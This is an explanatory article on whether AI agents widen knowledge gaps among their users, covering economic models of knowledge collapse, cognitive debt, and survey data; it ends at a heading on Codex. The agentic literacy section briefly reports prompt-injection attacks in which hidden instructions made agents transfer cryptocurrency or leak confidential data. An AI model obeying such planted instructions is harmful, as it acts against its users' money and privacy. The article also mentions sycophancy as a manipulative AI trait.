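# The knowledge gap among users of advanced AI agents

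## The June 2026 warnings and what "knowledge gap" can mean

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools, such as running code or browsing the web, with little instruction between the steps. A chatbot answers in conversation and leaves the user to act. As people hand agents whole tasks in programming, data analysis and office work, researchers have begun to ask what happens to those people's knowledge. "Knowledge gap" is a loose name for this worry. It can mean that users no longer understand the work an agent delivers in their name, that people who already know more get more out of agents, that some people have little idea what agents can do, or that a whole community stops learning things it used to know. These claims need different evidence, and some could be true while others are false.

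### What researchers warned of in June 2026

The broadest warning came on 9 June 2026 from thirty researchers, including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Brian Christian, who has written several popular books on computing. In *AI Epistemic Risks*, Yang, Casper and colleagues (2026) argue that AI endangers humanity's collective capacity to form accurate beliefs and reason well. They describe three mechanisms. First, AI can persuade and manipulate people, through misuse or through unintended traits such as sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree. Second, it encourages cognitive offloading, in which people hand mental work to a tool, in a way they consider qualitatively different from earlier technologies. Third, it creates feedback loops between people and AI systems, and among AI systems, that narrow the range of ideas both draw on. Yang and colleagues collected the emerging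 studies on each mechanism and reasoned about how the three might amplify one another. They also think AI could improve human reasoning more than any earlier tool, though not by default.

In their abstract, Yang and colleagues write about AI in general and do not mention agents. The claims about offloading apply most directly to users of agents, since a person who delegates a whole task hands over more thinking than a person who asks a question. But this is an inference, and it could be wrong, because someone who hands over the arithmetic may think harder about the rest. The claims about manipulation do not depend on agents.

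Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Robert West of EPFL, a Swiss technical university, gave a different warning in an editorial in *Science*. According to Pettersen (2026), who discussed the editorial on 6 June in *When the Creation Becomes Opaque*, they argue that the opportunity to keep AI understandable to people is shrinking, and that without "sustained efforts to keep AI intelligible" people may come to depend on systems they neither understand nor govern. Two of their reasons, as reported in TechRadar's *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up with AI*, are that AI systems now design and refine other AI systems, and that they are getting better at modeling human fear, uncertainty and the need to belong while people's understanding of AI shrinks.

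That warning is about understanding AI, which is different from understanding the work AI delivers. Either is possible without the other. Even if researchers could explain every computation inside a model, a manager who received a forty-page market analysis from it would still not know why page twelve leaves out Portugal. A careful reader may also be able to follow every cell of a short spreadsheet produced by a model that nobody can explain. Horvitz and West's argument concerns humanity as a whole and gives no particular reason to expect a divide among users.

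Other warnings dealt more directly with work. In a Scientific American (2026) article first published on 18 June, one expert expects AI to take over the basic tasks that early-career professionals used to do. The expert thinks future programmers may then not understand the foundations of coding well, and that the same goes for accounting and law. This forecast holds only if beginners get no hands-on experience some other way. Christopher Cotton raises a similar worry specifically about agents in the Smith School of Business' *When AI Agents Are Too Smart for Our Own Good*. Cotton compares agents to over-involved parents who do their child's school assignments, so that the homework is fine but the child hasn't learned from it. The comparison is apt only where struggling with a task teaches the skill, which is surely true of some office chores and not others.

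Also in June, MIT News reported on an MIT Media Lab experiment with chatbots rather than agents. Participants relied on the chatbots for a month to verify facts, and got worse at detecting misinformation on their own once the chatbots were gone. The experiment measured unassisted performance, meaning how well a person does a task after losing the AI, on judgments about news items. It did not test whether delegating a week of data analysis has the same effect.

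### One forecast from a chatbot and from an agent

In *AI & Humans*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier distinguishes familiar AI tools, which take a single action by answering one question, from agentic systems, which take many actions. The effect on a user's knowledge is easiest to see in an invented case.

A garden shop owner who knows little statistics wants to forecast next June's sales. She has a spreadsheet of monthly figures, with one February missing. Last June the shop sold 1,000 units, 300 of them to one landscaping firm in a single order. Sales this year are running 10 percent above the same months last year.

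She first asks a chatbot how to make a forecast. It replies that a simple method is to raise last June's sales by this year's growth rate. She then has to do this herself, so she finds the June row, works out the growth rate, wonders what to do about the empty February and types a formula. She may do all this badly, but she is aware of each choice because she can't continue until she makes it, and she has a fair chance of remembering the landscaper while typing "1,000".

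Then she gives the same spreadsheet to an agent and asks for a forecast. The agent opens the file and estimates the missing February figure. It decides whether to keep the large June order or remove it as an outlier, a value far out of line with the rest. It chooses a forecasting method and how many past months to use, tests the method on a few months it has held back, and writes a one-page summary with a chart. The owner sees only her request and the summary.

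The choices in between affect how much stock the owner buys. If the agent keeps the landscaper's order, the simple method gives 1,000 × 1.10 = 1,100 units. If it removes the order, the result is 700 × 1.10 = 770, so an owner who relies on the higher figure buys 43 percent more. Which figure is better depends on whether the landscaper will order again, and no statistical method can determine that from the spreadsheet. The owner could find out with a phone call, but only if she knew that the question had come up.

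These choices are usually visible in a log of code and commentary, the owner can ask about them, and a well-designed agent might stop and ask her about June. But a novice has to know where to look, and may read hundreds of lines of the log without understanding the choices. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), a study of how novices fare with agent software, lists five barriers they meet when they delegate. Users must work out what the agent can do, cope with its rigid way of collaborating and decode an overwhelming amount of communication, while the agent has a poor grasp of its own capabilities and presumes the user's complete trust.

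The distinction between chatbots and agents is less sharp in actual products than in this example. Many chat services can now run code and work on files, so the same service may act as a chatbot for one task and an agent for another, depending on how much of the task the user hands over.

### Four gaps in one spreadsheet

The understanding gap is the difference between the work an agent delivers and what its user understands of that work. One could measure it by asking the shop owner what happened to the June order, or by telling her that the landscaper has gone out of business and asking her to correct the forecast. The gap does not measure error, since a user may understand little of an excellent forecast or fully understand a bad one. But the gap does its damage when the agent is wrong, because users may not be able to tell. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal et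 al., 2026) points out that agents can produce plausible-looking work that users struggle to evaluate. People have always paid accountants and surveyors for work they could not follow, but an accountant can lose their licence, whereas the shop owner may be the only person who can catch the agent's mistake.

A second owner gives the same agent the same file, but tells it to leave out one-off orders and report the method's error on the months it held back. Her forecast is better. The gap between users is this difference in results between those who bring more knowledge to an agent and those who bring less. Two kinds of knowledge can produce it. Domain expertise is knowledge of the task's subject, which in this case means knowing the landscaper. AI fluency is skill at working with AI, including framing requests, checking results and correcting course. Most of the barriers in *Why Johnny Can't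 Use Agents* affect people who lack AI fluency. Which kind matters more is an empirical question. In its June 2026 study of the coding agent Claude Code, Anthropic concluded that domain expertise matters more than coding proficiency.

A third owner has never thought of giving a spreadsheet to an AI system, because she tried a free chatbot only once, to look something up. Her case illustrates an awareness gap, a difference in what people know about what current AI can and cannot do. *The three realities of AI* (Axios, April 2026) quoted Andrej Karpathy, a former AI leader at OpenAI and Tesla, on a "growing gap in understanding of AI capability". Karpathy added that many people base their view of AI on a single session with the free version of ChatGPT. He said he was spending 16 hours a day giving commands to swarms of agents.

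*Haves, have-nots and know-nots* (Axios, July 2026) gives some idea of the proportions. Nearly half of US adults use AI chatbots, most commonly for basic information search. OpenAI counted more than 50 million paying subscribers among over 900 million weekly ChatGPT users, and people who run coding agents are a small part of even the paying group. These figures measure use and are only weak evidence of awareness, since a person may know well what agents do and have no need for one.

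In November, the educator Mike Caulfield described the same gap from the practitioner's side in *What working with agents is like (for educators who don’t know)* (Caulfield, 2026). Caulfield reports giving up on several attempts to describe the work because the average person's idea of AI is now so far from a practitioner's. Caulfield also thinks that many people who discuss AI in education have an understanding that dates from 2024. The project Caulfield finally described includes an agent that collects the actions and statements of US presidential administrations from news reports, checks them against definitions and removes duplicates where several outlets covered one event. Another tool then rates more than 30,000 events for significance and controversy. People who think of AI as a search box would not guess that it could do this. Still, Karpathy and Caulfield are both heavy users describing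 everybody else, and their sense that the gap is growing is an impression. Awareness also includes knowing what AI cannot do, and an owner who assumes that the agent will somehow know about the landscaper overestimates it.

Shared knowledge is the general knowledge that a community holds in common and maintains through its members' learning. Suppose garden-shop owners in one region used to compare notes each winter on why June sales run high and which customers distort the figures. If they all delegate their forecasts, fewer of them will have worked out anything worth sharing, and a newcomer will have nobody to ask. This loss may not show in anyone's sales. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents an economic model in which general knowledge can eventually vanish even while people receive high-quality personal advice. Losing shared knowledge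 also differs from a gap between people, because everyone in the trade may lose the same knowledge at the same time.

These four quantities can move in opposite directions. If next year's agent always asks about unusual orders, the careless owner's forecast becomes as good as the careful owner's, and the gap between users closes. But if the careful owner finds nothing to correct month after month and stops reading the log, her understanding gap widens. Free agents on every phone might close most of the awareness gap but speed up the loss of shared knowledge, because more people would stop working things out for themselves. An agent that explained each of its choices in plain language would narrow the understanding gap for the owners who read the explanations, but if those were mostly the better-informed owners, it would widen the gap between users. A trial in which novices catch up with experts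 therefore doesn't refute a warning about understanding, and a survey that finds widespread ignorance of agents doesn't show whether their users are learning less.

### The knowledge gap hypothesis of 1970

Communication researchers have used "knowledge gap" in another sense for half a century. In 1970 Phillip Tichenor, George Donohue and Clarice Olien, of the University of Minnesota, proposed that as more mass-media information flows into a society, people of higher socioeconomic status tend to acquire it faster than people of lower status, so the gap in knowledge between them tends to grow. They reasoned that better-educated people read more easily, have more background knowledge to connect new facts to, and have more acquaintances who discuss public affairs, and that the print media of the time were written largely for them. Under this hypothesis both groups learn, but one learns faster.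 With AI agents, both groups might come to know less, because an agent can deliver a finished forecast without its user working through any of the reasoning. The gap may also separate people who differ in expertise but not in status. A shop owner with thirty years in the trade and no degree, for example, may get more from an agent than a young graduate.

The awareness gap is the closest to the 1970 idea, since news about AI spreads much as other news does. Sai Wang and colleagues at Hong Kong Baptist University found the usual social pattern in data on 10,087 US adults from the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel. People with more education or income were more aware of AI, felt more familiar with it and used it more, according to the publisher's announcement of the study, Taylor & Francis' *Rich more likely to use AI study finds*. Education was more closely tied to use than income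 was. Awareness here mostly meant recognising where AI is at work, such as in a streaming service's recommendations, and people's sense of being well informed about AI predicted awareness better than their use of it did. The study concerned AI in everyday applications, and recognising those is very different from knowing what an agent can do with a spreadsheet.

### When a difference counts as a created gap

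The announcement also states that AI "is creating a new and distinct form of digital inequality". The survey doesn't show this, because a difference between groups at one moment doesn't reveal how that difference arose. More educated people tend to know more about most subjects, so a survey about AI would probably find an educational difference even if AI had changed nothing.

Suppose, for example, that experts using an agent succeed at eight tasks in ten and novices using it succeed at five, a gap of three tasks. If experts succeeded at five and novices at four before they had the agent, the gap has tripled. If experts had succeeded at seven and novices at one, the gap has halved, because the agent helped novices more than experts. A researcher who has only the results with the agent cannot tell whether the gap grew or shrank.

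Tichenor, Donohue and Olien saw the difficulty. They looked at polls repeated over the years, and they also reasoned that at any one time knowledge should correlate more strongly with education on heavily publicised topics than on obscure ones. Their hypothesis could therefore be tested with data from a single point in time, but only by comparing topics that had received different amounts of publicity.

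A change over time doesn't establish its cause. Axios described a virtuous cycle among power users, based on a March 2026 Anthropic report in which experienced users attempted harder tasks and succeeded more often. Experience may have made them better, or the people who were good at it from the start may have stayed while the others gave up. Either explanation would produce the same figures, but only the first is a cycle. Following the same people over time helps distinguish the two. The cleanest way to measure the agent's own effect is to randomly give some people an agent and others none, then see whether the gap between knowledgeable people and the rest is larger among those who got one.

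Even then, whether agents widen or narrow the gap can depend on how it is measured. Suppose a novice finishes ten reports a month and an expert twenty, and with agents they finish thirty and fifty. The difference between them has grown from ten reports to twenty, but the ratio of the expert's output to the novice's has fallen from 2 to about 1.67. Both measures are valid, so anyone who claims that agents widen or narrow a gap has to say which one they are using.

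The hard part of assessing the understanding gap is choosing what to compare with. Without an agent, the shop owner might have built the forecast by hand and learned something. She might equally have hired a consultant and filed the report unread, or ordered what she ordered last year. The agent reduces her understanding only if she would otherwise have done the work herself.

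## Theories of how agents could reduce or divide what people know

Whether the shop owner would have made the forecast herself depends on how much effort it takes and what she gains from it. Acemoglu and two colleagues at MIT built their February 2026 model of knowledge collapse around that choice. In their model, people learn mostly to solve their own problems, and in doing so they add a little to what everyone knows. An agent that solves the problem for them removes much of their reason to learn, so they add less and shared knowledge shrinks. It may shrink only a little or disappear entirely.

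### One effort, two kinds of knowledge

General knowledge is useful to everyone in a field. For garden shops, it would include how demand changes with the seasons and how a one-off order affects an average. Context-specific knowledge is about one person's situation, such as whether the landscaper will order again. In the model, each person estimates two unknown quantities, one shared by the whole community and one specific to her. An estimate counts as right if it falls within a fixed margin of the truth. The shared quantity drifts at random from period to period, so general knowledge goes out of date unless people keep learning.

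The model measures knowledge as precision, which is one divided by the variance of a person's error, so high precision means small errors. Call the precision of general knowledge X and that of context-specific knowledge Y. G(X) is the probability that an estimate with precision X is right. (With normally distributed errors and a margin of 1, it equals 2Φ(√X) − 1, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function.) A person's expected payoff is then

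U = B·G(X) + C·G(X)·G(Y) − e^α/α

B is the value of getting the general part right on its own, and C is the extra value of getting both parts right. e is effort, and the last term is the burden of that effort. Because α is greater than 1, each further unit of effort adds more burden than the one before. Getting only the specific part right has no value. Acemoglu and colleagues give the example of a doctor who observes the symptoms but doesn't understand the disease.

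What the person knows about her own case has three sources:

Y = s + λe + τ

Here s is what she knows without trying, λ is how much a unit of effort teaches her, and τ is the accuracy of the agent's recommendation. She increases her effort until one more unit costs as much as it brings in:

C·G(X)·λ·g(Y) = e^(α−1)

The function g is the slope of G, or the extra chance of being right that comes from a little more precision. It falls as precision rises, since someone who is already nearly sure gains little from checking again. Accurate recommendations therefore lower effort, because a higher τ raises Y, which lowers g(Y) and reduces the benefit of studying one's own case. General knowledge has the opposite effect. A higher X raises the left side, because understanding the field makes it more worthwhile to understand one's own case.

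Nothing in this condition rewards her for what her effort teaches other people. It does teach them something, and that by-product is the only thing that replenishes the stock:

X′ = 1 / [D + 1/(X + m·I·e)]

X′ is the stock in the next period, m is the amount of general knowledge that a unit of effort produces, I is the number of people who pool what they learn, and D is the variance that the drift adds each period. The community first adds m·I·e to its stock, and the drift then reduces the total. If nobody learns anything, the variance 1/X grows by D every period and the stock shrinks towards zero.

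### An illustration over ten periods

The following numbers are invented and only show how the equations behave. Let B = 0, C = 1, α = 1.2, s = 0.5, λ = 3, m·I = 20 and D = 0.5. Without an agent, the community settles at an effort of about 0.11 per person, which exactly offsets the drift. People get the general part right 74 percent of the time and the specific part right 64 percent of the time. They get both right 47 percent of the time, and subtracting 0.06 for effort leaves a payoff of 0.41. In period 1, an agent with accuracy τ = 1.5 arrives.

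| Period | General part right | Specific part right | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the agent | 74% | 64% | 0.41 |
| 1 | 74% | 84% | 0.62 |
| 2 | 62% | 84% | 0.53 |
| 3 | 55% | 84% | 0.46 |
| 4 | 49% | 84% | 0.42 |
| 5 | 45% | 84% | 0.38 |
| 10 | 34% | 84% | 0.29 |

Users' effort falls by more than 99 percent in period 1, but their payoff rises by half because they still have the general knowledge that earlier people built up. By period 5, users are worse off than they were before the agent arrived. Given the stock of knowledge they inherit, however, each still does better with the agent than without it, so telling them about the danger would not change their choice.

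The collapse here is fast because the invented agent is very accurate and people respond to it very strongly. The same community does better with less accurate agents. At an accuracy of 0.2, the long-run payoff is 0.43, slightly above the 0.41 without an agent. At an accuracy of 0.4, the payoff is 0.40. Just below an accuracy of 0.5, it drops abruptly from about 0.3 to zero.

### Why welfare rises and then falls

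This rise and fall is a general result of the model, under a mild condition on how much people initially know about their own cases, though in some cases welfare only falls and the best accuracy is zero. A more accurate agent directly helps users get the specific part right more often, but indirectly harms them by reducing the long-run stock of general knowledge. As accuracy grows, the benefit shrinks because there are fewer errors left to remove, while the harm grows because each bit of general knowledge matters more when little is left.

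The tipping point depends on how people's effort changes when the stock is small. According to the stock equation, the effort needed to keep a small stock constant is roughly proportional to X², so when the stock halves, a quarter of the effort is enough. The effort people actually make depends on the elasticity of effort, 1/(α−1), which is the percentage by which effort falls when the return on it falls by 1 percent. For small X, the return is proportional to the square root of X, so effort is proportional to X raised to half the elasticity. With an elasticity of 5, as in the illustration, halving the stock cuts effort to about 18 percent. That is less than the quarter needed, so the stock shrinks again. With an elasticity of 3, effort falls only to 35 percent, and the stock recovers.

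When the elasticity is above 4, a community's stock falls to zero if it drops below a critical level and stays high if it remains above that level. As agents become more accurate, the critical level rises and the high stock falls until the two meet. Beyond that point, the stock always falls to zero. When the elasticity is below 4, there is no critical level. The stock still falls as agents improve, but it approaches zero only as their accuracy grows without limit.

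### Moratoriums, caps and larger communities

Acemoglu and colleagues analyse how a regulator could address this by adding random noise to the agent's recommendations. The best long-run policy is to suppress the recommendations entirely at first, so that people have to learn for themselves and the stock of knowledge recovers, and then to cap agents' accuracy at the level that maximises long-run welfare. The initial moratorium is unnecessary if the stock starts high enough, and it fails if the stock has already fallen below the level from which a community could recover without agents.

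The result counts only long-run average welfare, so it gives no weight to the losses of people who live through the moratorium, even though those losses are large in the illustration. It is also unclear who would enforce the cap. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, point out that no developer wants to make its own product worse and that a worldwide cap would need international rules on something as hard to define as accuracy. They think limits within particular professions, several of which already regulate advice, are more realistic.

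The other remedy is to pool human knowledge better, which raises I. A higher I increases welfare at any level of AI accuracy and makes collapse less likely. The MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary for policymakers, gives the examples of public forums, professional networks, open repositories and internet search. It also says, without giving details, that other policies could reduce people's reliance on AI recommendations.

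Pooling has a strong limit, however, because in very large communities the accuracy at which collapse becomes certain grows only with the logarithm of I. With the illustration's α of 1.2, a community ten times as large could tolerate only about 0.9 more units of accuracy. The welfare-maximising accuracy settles at 1/α of the collapse threshold, which is always above 80 percent because a trap exists only when α is below 1.25. Acemoglu and colleagues stress that the best policy keeps accuracy away from the tipping point, but a margin of less than 20 percent might be too small for a regulator who had to estimate the threshold from poor data.

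### Does AI only replace effort?

The model adds AI and effort together in Y, which makes them substitutes. An agent that asked the owner about the landscaper, or explained its choices so that she learned faster, would need a different equation. Some people also spend the time they save on harder problems, and may learn more from them. The experiments on learning, discussed later, provide evidence on how often AI displaces effort. Even if it usually does, a trap can occur only if effort falls more than 4 percent for each 1 percent fall in its return, and Acemoglu and colleagues do not estimate how much effort falls.

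Kallel and El Louadi think the key unknown is how strongly people's effort responds to AI accuracy. They expect the response to be weak among doctors, lawyers and engineers, who have licences, liability and reputations to protect, and stronger where nobody checks whether a person has learned anything. They propose measuring it as AI tools reach different firms or regions at different times. The threshold of 4, however, applies to a different elasticity, the response of effort to the return on effort, so a researcher would have to convert one into the other before saying whether a profession is in danger.

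The most direct evidence that shared knowledge is already being harmed comes from Stack Overflow, a public website where programmers answer each other's questions. Kallel and El Louadi cite a 2024 study in which questions fell by about a quarter, relative to comparable platforms, in the six months after ChatGPT's release. This fits the model, since a programmer who gets a private answer leaves no public one for others to use. But these discussions may have moved to private chats and company wikis, where researchers can't count them. A fall in questions also doesn't show that programmers know less, and ChatGPT was then a chatbot rather than an agent.

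AI clearly adds to general knowledge in some fields, contrary to the assumption that it adds none. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, has given biologists a great deal of it. Acemoglu and colleagues extend their model so that AI contributes a fixed amount of general knowledge each period. The stock of general knowledge then never reaches zero, but it still falls as recommendations become more accurate. This result depends on the contribution staying fixed. In Kallel and El Louadi's sketch, the contribution grows with accuracy, so the stock can rise as AI improves. Their assumption seems more natural, since the same advances may produce both better advice and more discoveries.

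In a further extension, better AI improves the pooling of human knowledge, so the effective size of the community grows exponentially with accuracy. The stock of knowledge still vanishes in the end unless this growth is fast enough, because better pooling multiplies human effort, which becomes almost zero. With the illustration's α, each additional unit of accuracy would have to make the community's effective size about twelve times as large to prevent this.

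In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Hollis Robbins objects to the model's assumption that people are all identical, live for one period and learn only to solve their own problems. Robbins draws on the anthropology of grandmothers, who devote themselves to helping the young survive long after having their own children. Societies likewise have senior experts whose main work is producing and preserving general knowledge, and they still have a reason to do it when an agent gives good personal advice. Even a few such experts would keep the stock of general knowledge from reaching zero, for the same mathematical reason that a fixed contribution from AI would.

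This objection is stronger against complete collapse than against decline, because everyone else still contributes less. Also, if beginners stop learning, there will be fewer experts in thirty years. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a model by Enrique Ide in which automating entry-level work interrupts the passing of tacit knowledge from experts to novices.

A less discussed assumption of the model is that the AI gives advice about a person's own case, which she must combine with general knowledge to benefit. Agents that carry out the whole task may supply the general knowledge themselves. The shop owner can place the order her agent recommends without knowing anything about seasonal demand, and the order may be right. If so, decisions could stay good after people lose the knowledge behind them, and the payoff in the illustration would not fall as it does. People would still lose understanding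 and the ability to notice errors, but the model assigns no value to either for its own sake.

Kallel and El Louadi also suggest testing whether AI advice gets worse in fields where people have stopped contributing. They call this the model's most distinctive prediction, but it comes from their own reconstruction of the model. Acemoglu and colleagues keep the quality of AI advice (τ) fixed, so finding that it had not declined would not refute their model.

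Other models reach a similar conclusion. According to *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026), Baumann and colleagues model people who choose between effort and a generative model whose benefit declines with use, and welfare can again fall below its level before AI. The result therefore doesn't depend on one set of equations, but this model isn't independent evidence for it, because it also assumes that AI is an alternative to effort.

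### A common loss or a divided population

The knowledge-collapse model predicts no gap between users, because everyone in a given period makes the same effort, receives equally accurate advice and loses the same general knowledge. One could at most extend it to predict a gap between communities, if one community started above the critical stock and another below it. A model has to include differences in skill to predict a divide among individuals.

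*Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026) presents a simple model of how people's skills and their use of AI affect each other. Each person either works alone and earns in proportion to their skill, or uses AI and earns the same as every other AI user. Working alone builds skill and using AI erodes it. People occasionally compare themselves with someone else and tend to copy whoever earns more. AI output also loses some value as more people produce similar work.

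If the loss of skill outweighs this loss of originality, the population can settle into either low AI use with high skill or high AI use with low skill. The second state is hard to leave because most people in it have lost the skill that would make working alone worthwhile. In one case, where a fully skilled person working alone earns 1, people switch to AI en masse when its benefit reaches about 0.925 and switch back only when it falls to about 0.325.

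Whether people's skills also become unequal depends on how often they switch between working alone and using AI. If they switch often, everyone has a similar mix of practice and disuse, and skills stay close together. If they rarely switch, the population can split into highly skilled people who work alone and people who depend on AI. Average skill and AI use may be the same in both cases, so a survey that reported only averages would miss the split. In this model, two AI users with very different skills earn the same, and the difference in their performance appears only when they work without AI.

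In *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*, Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong (2026) attribute a divide in skill to differences in people's ability to judge what AI gives them. In their basic model, less skilled workers put more effort into a job because they need to, and since effort builds skill, they tend to catch up. Aouad and colleagues then assume that the AI sometimes fails to help and that workers differ in how they handle its failures. Over part of the skill range, more skilled workers now put in more effort than less skilled ones. Workers with an early lead keep learning while others fall back, and in the long run people cluster around two or more skill levels, with fewer in between.

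This resembles the gap between users that the warnings describe, and it suggests why domain expertise might matter. But the result holds only when AI assistance is above a certain level, and Aouad and colleagues derive it for one particular production function. Reliability also matters, because the ability to judge agents' work would be worth less if agents failed less often or clearly reported their failures.

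### Cognitive debt

In *Cognitive Debt* (June 2026), Shuchen Meng of New York University proposed a model in which the danger stays hidden while things go well. Meng describes each person by two quantities. Cognitive capital, k, is the ability to reason and check work without AI. Cognitive debt, b, is the accumulated work that a person has produced with AI and could not reproduce, verify or correct alone. This debt is very nearly the understanding gap, treated as something that builds up over time. Software engineers use "cognitive debt" differently. In *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026), it means a team's lost understanding of its own system, which limits how well the team can reason about changes.

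Each period a person chooses a, the share of demanding mental steps to hand to AI, and x, the amount of deliberate practice. In normal times output is k·F(a, q), where q is the quality of the AI and F grows with both. AI thus multiplies whatever ability the person has, and someone with no ability gets nothing from it. When the AI fails or the task is beyond it, F is smaller and the person also loses an amount proportional to b. The two quantities change as follows:

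k′ = (1 − δ)k + ℓ(1 − a) + νx

b′ = (1 + r)b + d(a) − ρx

Capital fades at rate δ and recovers through unaided work, ℓ(1 − a), and through practice. Debt grows at rate r, increases further with AI use, d(a), and falls with practice. The parameters ν and ρ measure how effective practice is. People knowingly take on some debt because they get the extra output before the debt harms them.

Meng's main result is a "cognitive Minsky moment", named after the economist Hyman Minsky, who argued that calm periods encourage the borrowing that makes the next financial crisis worse. People estimate the risk of an AI failure from how often they have seen one, and each quiet period lowers their estimate by a fixed fraction. An estimate that starts at 30 percent and falls by a tenth of its value each time reaches about 10 percent after ten periods. As people feel safer, they hand more work to AI, which adds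 debt and reduces practice. The true risk of a crisis rises with the ratio of total debt to total capital, so it grows while people think it is shrinking. After a failure, people under pressure to meet output targets may repair the damage with still more AI. Meng's proposed remedies include a tax on AI use that rises with this ratio and professional examinations without AI.

Several steps in this argument are weaker than the analogy makes them seem. The introduction attributes the divergence to rational updating, but Meng later concedes that people who understood how the risk arises need not feel safer after a quiet spell. The divergence therefore depends on people learning from the wrong statistics, which may well happen but is an assumption of the model. The model also assumes that debt grows faster than ability fades, which largely ensures that the ratio rises. Financial debt compounds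 because a contract requires it, but a person's failure to understand last June's forecast may either make this June's harder to check or stop mattering once the plants are sold.

Meng's proof also leaves out the effect of eroding ability on AI use. Meng weighs only people's falling fear of failure, which raises AI use, against the falling quality of AI, which lowers it. But elsewhere in the model, people with less cognitive capital gain less from AI and so use less of it, so if ability erodes, this should also slow the rise in AI use. The spiral may still occur, but it needs one more condition than Meng states.

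Meng predicts that more capable people will gain more from AI, hand over more of their thinking and lose their ability faster. The gap in unaided ability between them and less capable people would then shrink and, Meng argues, eventually reverse. Meng acknowledges that this requires AI to help skilled people more at the margin. If AI helps the less skilled more, they would lose ability faster instead, and the gap would widen.

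The equations support the narrowing more strongly than the reversal. AI use depends on a person's current ability, so two groups that have become equal should use AI equally, and the former leaders have no lasting reason to fall behind. A model with discrete periods can overshoot equality, but the group now ahead would then use more AI and start to lose its lead.

These models' predictions about a divide thus depend largely on how much skill adds to the benefit of AI. Frigerio and colleagues assume that it adds nothing, while Meng assumes that the benefit is proportional to ability. In the model by Aouad and colleagues, much depends on how skill affects the handling of AI's failures. Researchers cannot choose among these assumptions by theory alone, but they can do so with randomised trials that compare skilled and unskilled users.

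### Agentic literacy debt

*Agentic Literacy Debt* (Nama, May 2026) is a conceptual paper with no data of its own that applies the idea of debt to what people learn about agents. Nama argues that AI literacy courses and frameworks prepare people for chatbots by teaching them to read an answer, judge it and decide what to do.

Nama argues that this fails in three ways with an agent. The user never sees most of the steps, so she cannot judge them. She cannot always reconsider before something happens, because an agent may send a payment or delete a file at once. And the agent acts in her place, on authority she has given it. She needs something closer to the skill of supervising an employee. She has to decide what the agent may do, watch it, know who is responsible if it causes harm, and recognise that others can manipulate it through the material it reads.

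Nama's main example is an attack on users of OpenClaw, a popular consumer agent. Attackers hid instructions in public social-media posts, and agents that read the posts transferred cryptocurrency without their owners' authorisation. A similar weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, allowed an attacker to extract an organisation's confidential data with a single email.

Nama describes the shortfall as a debt because it compounds. Users who have granted one permission without reading it grant the next more easily, out of habit, and rarely withdraw old ones. The shortfall also grows as agents begin to interact with other agents, because these chains are harder to oversee than any single system. Institutions that skip training for one deployment also lack the capacity to provide it for the next. The organisations that deploy agents create the debt, but users, patients and customers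 bear the consequences. Nama considers the problem permanent unless the way people learn changes, because national curricula take five to seven years to revise and agents change within months.

Evidence supports parts of this argument. The attacks show that a user can follow every rule about judging outputs and still suffer harm. Readers can check the claim about teaching against the frameworks. Nama names three that cover neither delegation nor oversight, including UNESCO's 2024 framework for students. The figures on wider harm are much less direct evidence, and Nama calls them illustrative. The research on trust in medicine concerns systems that advise clinicians, and the billions of dollars in fraud losses include fraud of every kind. Nama also cites internet use in Asia and the Pacific, at 49 percent of rural and 83 percent of urban residents, which shows unequal access but does not measure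 skill with agents.

The claim that the debt compounds rests on analogies to technical debt in software and to the "education debt" that the education researcher Gloria Ladson-Billings described in American schools. Nama measures none of the three channels. To show compounding, researchers would have to follow users over time and find, for example, that they examine their tenth permission request less carefully than their first. The opposite is also possible, since people who work with agents every day may learn to supervise them without any course. Some lessons also remain useful when products change, since someone who has learned to ask what an agent is allowed to do, and whether she can undo it, can ask the same questions about next year's agent.

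Literacy also cannot prevent some of the harm. The owners of the manipulated agents could not see the hidden instructions, and knowing that such attacks exist would have helped them only if they could limit their agents' spending. Nama accepts this and asks developers to change the defaults, which often consist of a single "Allow" button and a log written for programmers. Requiring agents to ask before every payment would protect even users who had never heard of the attack.

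## Surveys and usage records on who uses agents

Surveys give only a rough idea of how many people hand over much of their work to agents, because most ask about AI in general rather than agents. According to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*, a regularly updated set of polls, in August 2026 53 percent of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, 32 percent at least a few times a week and 16 percent every day. Daily use reached 44 percent in technology, 29 percent in finance and 24 percent in professional services, but no more than 17 percent in any other industry. The daily figures include both employees who have a chatbot polish one email each morning and those who run five agents at once.

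In the second quarter, employees mostly used AI for writing, research and problem-solving, according to Kemp's *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points*. Those who used it for coding or automation, the uses closest to what agents do, reported the largest productivity gains. In November, Kemp's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) reported that frequent users spent less time searching and writing, while most noticed no change in mental effort. This may not make the models in which AI displaces effort less worrying, because they concern the effort that teaches people about their field, which could shrink while total effort stays the same.

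*AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 38,375 US adults in the summer, about 20,000 of them workers. Eight percent of workers accounted for half of the hours that workers said AI saved them. Among workers with a graduate degree, 59 percent said AI saved them at least an hour a week, compared with 20 percent of high-school graduates.

Most of that difference comes from whether people use AI at all. At least monthly, 74 percent of graduate-degree holders used it for work, compared with 30 percent of high-school graduates. Among these users, about 80 percent of the graduate-degree holders and 67 percent of the high-school graduates saved time. If high-school graduates had used AI as widely as graduate-degree holders, and the new users had saved time at the same rate as the existing high-school-graduate users, roughly three quarters of the gap would have disappeared.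 The sample came from an online panel rather than random selection, and workers estimated their own savings. The calculation also doesn't explain why some people use AI and others don't. Gallup's *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed* (Jones, 2026) reported that AI users were more likely to have good jobs already, so part of their advantage may predate AI.

### OpenAI's records of Codex

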